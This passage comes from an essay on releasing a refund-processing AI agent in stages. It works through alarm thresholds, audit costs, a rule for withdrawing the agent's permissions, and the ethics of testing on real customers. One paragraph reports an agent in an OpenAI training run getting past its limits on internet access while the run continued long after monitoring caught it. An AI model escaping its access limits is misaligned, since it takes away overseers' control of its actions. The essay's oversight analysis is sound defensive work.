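With the alarm set at 3.4, the retailer would have a false alarm about once every two years and would notice the doubling after about seven weeks on average. It would notice a jump to 10% within a week.

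During those seven weeks, the extra 16 wrong refunds a week would cost about $9,000. Auditing 400 refunds a week would shorten the wait to less than two weeks and save about $6,500, but it would cost $600 more every week. The larger audit is worth paying for permanently only if the error rate doubles more often than once every 11 weeks. It makes more sense for the month after a planned change, when the retailer has reason to expect trouble.

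### A rule for withdrawing permissions

When the alarm goes off, making clerks approve every refund again saves money only if the error rate is above 4.2%. Reviewing the 1,600 additional refunds costs $3,200 a week. At a 2% error rate, clerks who catch 60% of mistakes would save only about $1,540.

A narrower withdrawal often works better. If the whole rise comes from one-tenth of the refunds, perhaps those for a new product line, then 11% of those refunds are wrong. Reviewing these 160 costs $320 a week and saves about $845. The retailer could write down the following rule before release:

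1. If the alarm follows a change to the agent, return to the previous version.
2. Otherwise, audit more refunds and look for a kind of request where the errors cluster. Clerks approve that kind again.
3. If the errors don't cluster, raise the approval threshold. If the rate passes 4.2%, clerks approve every refund.
4. Restore a permission only after the corrected agent has met the limited-write criterion for it again.

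Control failures, such as a payment to another card, still stop the agent at once. The rule also requires enough staff to review refunds. Reviewing 1,600 refunds a week takes 53 hours, and a retailer that has let go of the clerks who did this work can't withdraw the agent's permission without leaving customers waiting.

An agent can keep running long after monitoring detects a problem. In September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the limits on its internet access. Mediafax reports that monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but that the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) gives the company's conditions for resuming as proof that the gap is closed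 and further attack testing. The retailer should decide in advance what would justify a restart, because the pressure to resume will be strongest while the agent is off.

### Learning on real people

If the agent refuses a customer's valid claim, she might object that she never agreed to help test it. Staging doesn't remove that objection, because the limited-write stage exists partly to find out what goes wrong with real customers.

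Some failures can be found only in full production, including those caused by customers who adapt, attackers who wait until there is money to be made, and faults in the live payment account. This is the usual defence for failures found that late, but a company that skips the earlier stages can't use it for a double payment after a time-out, which a sandbox could have revealed.

Staging also reduces harm, mainly because mistakes take time to notice. A fault that affects 1% of single-write refunds and is discovered after 30 days would affect about 73 customers at full traffic, but about seven at a tenth of traffic. If the retailer could spot the first wrong refund immediately, a full release would harm no more people than a staged one.

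For small refunds, the reply seems strong enough if customers know an agent is handling their claim, can easily reach a clerk, and get their money if the agent was wrong. It is much weaker where the company can't repair the harm, or where the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. The people affected by OpenAI's published result, for example, were neither its testers nor its customers. The retailer doesn't need the reply for bulk cancellations, because a clerk still approves every one.
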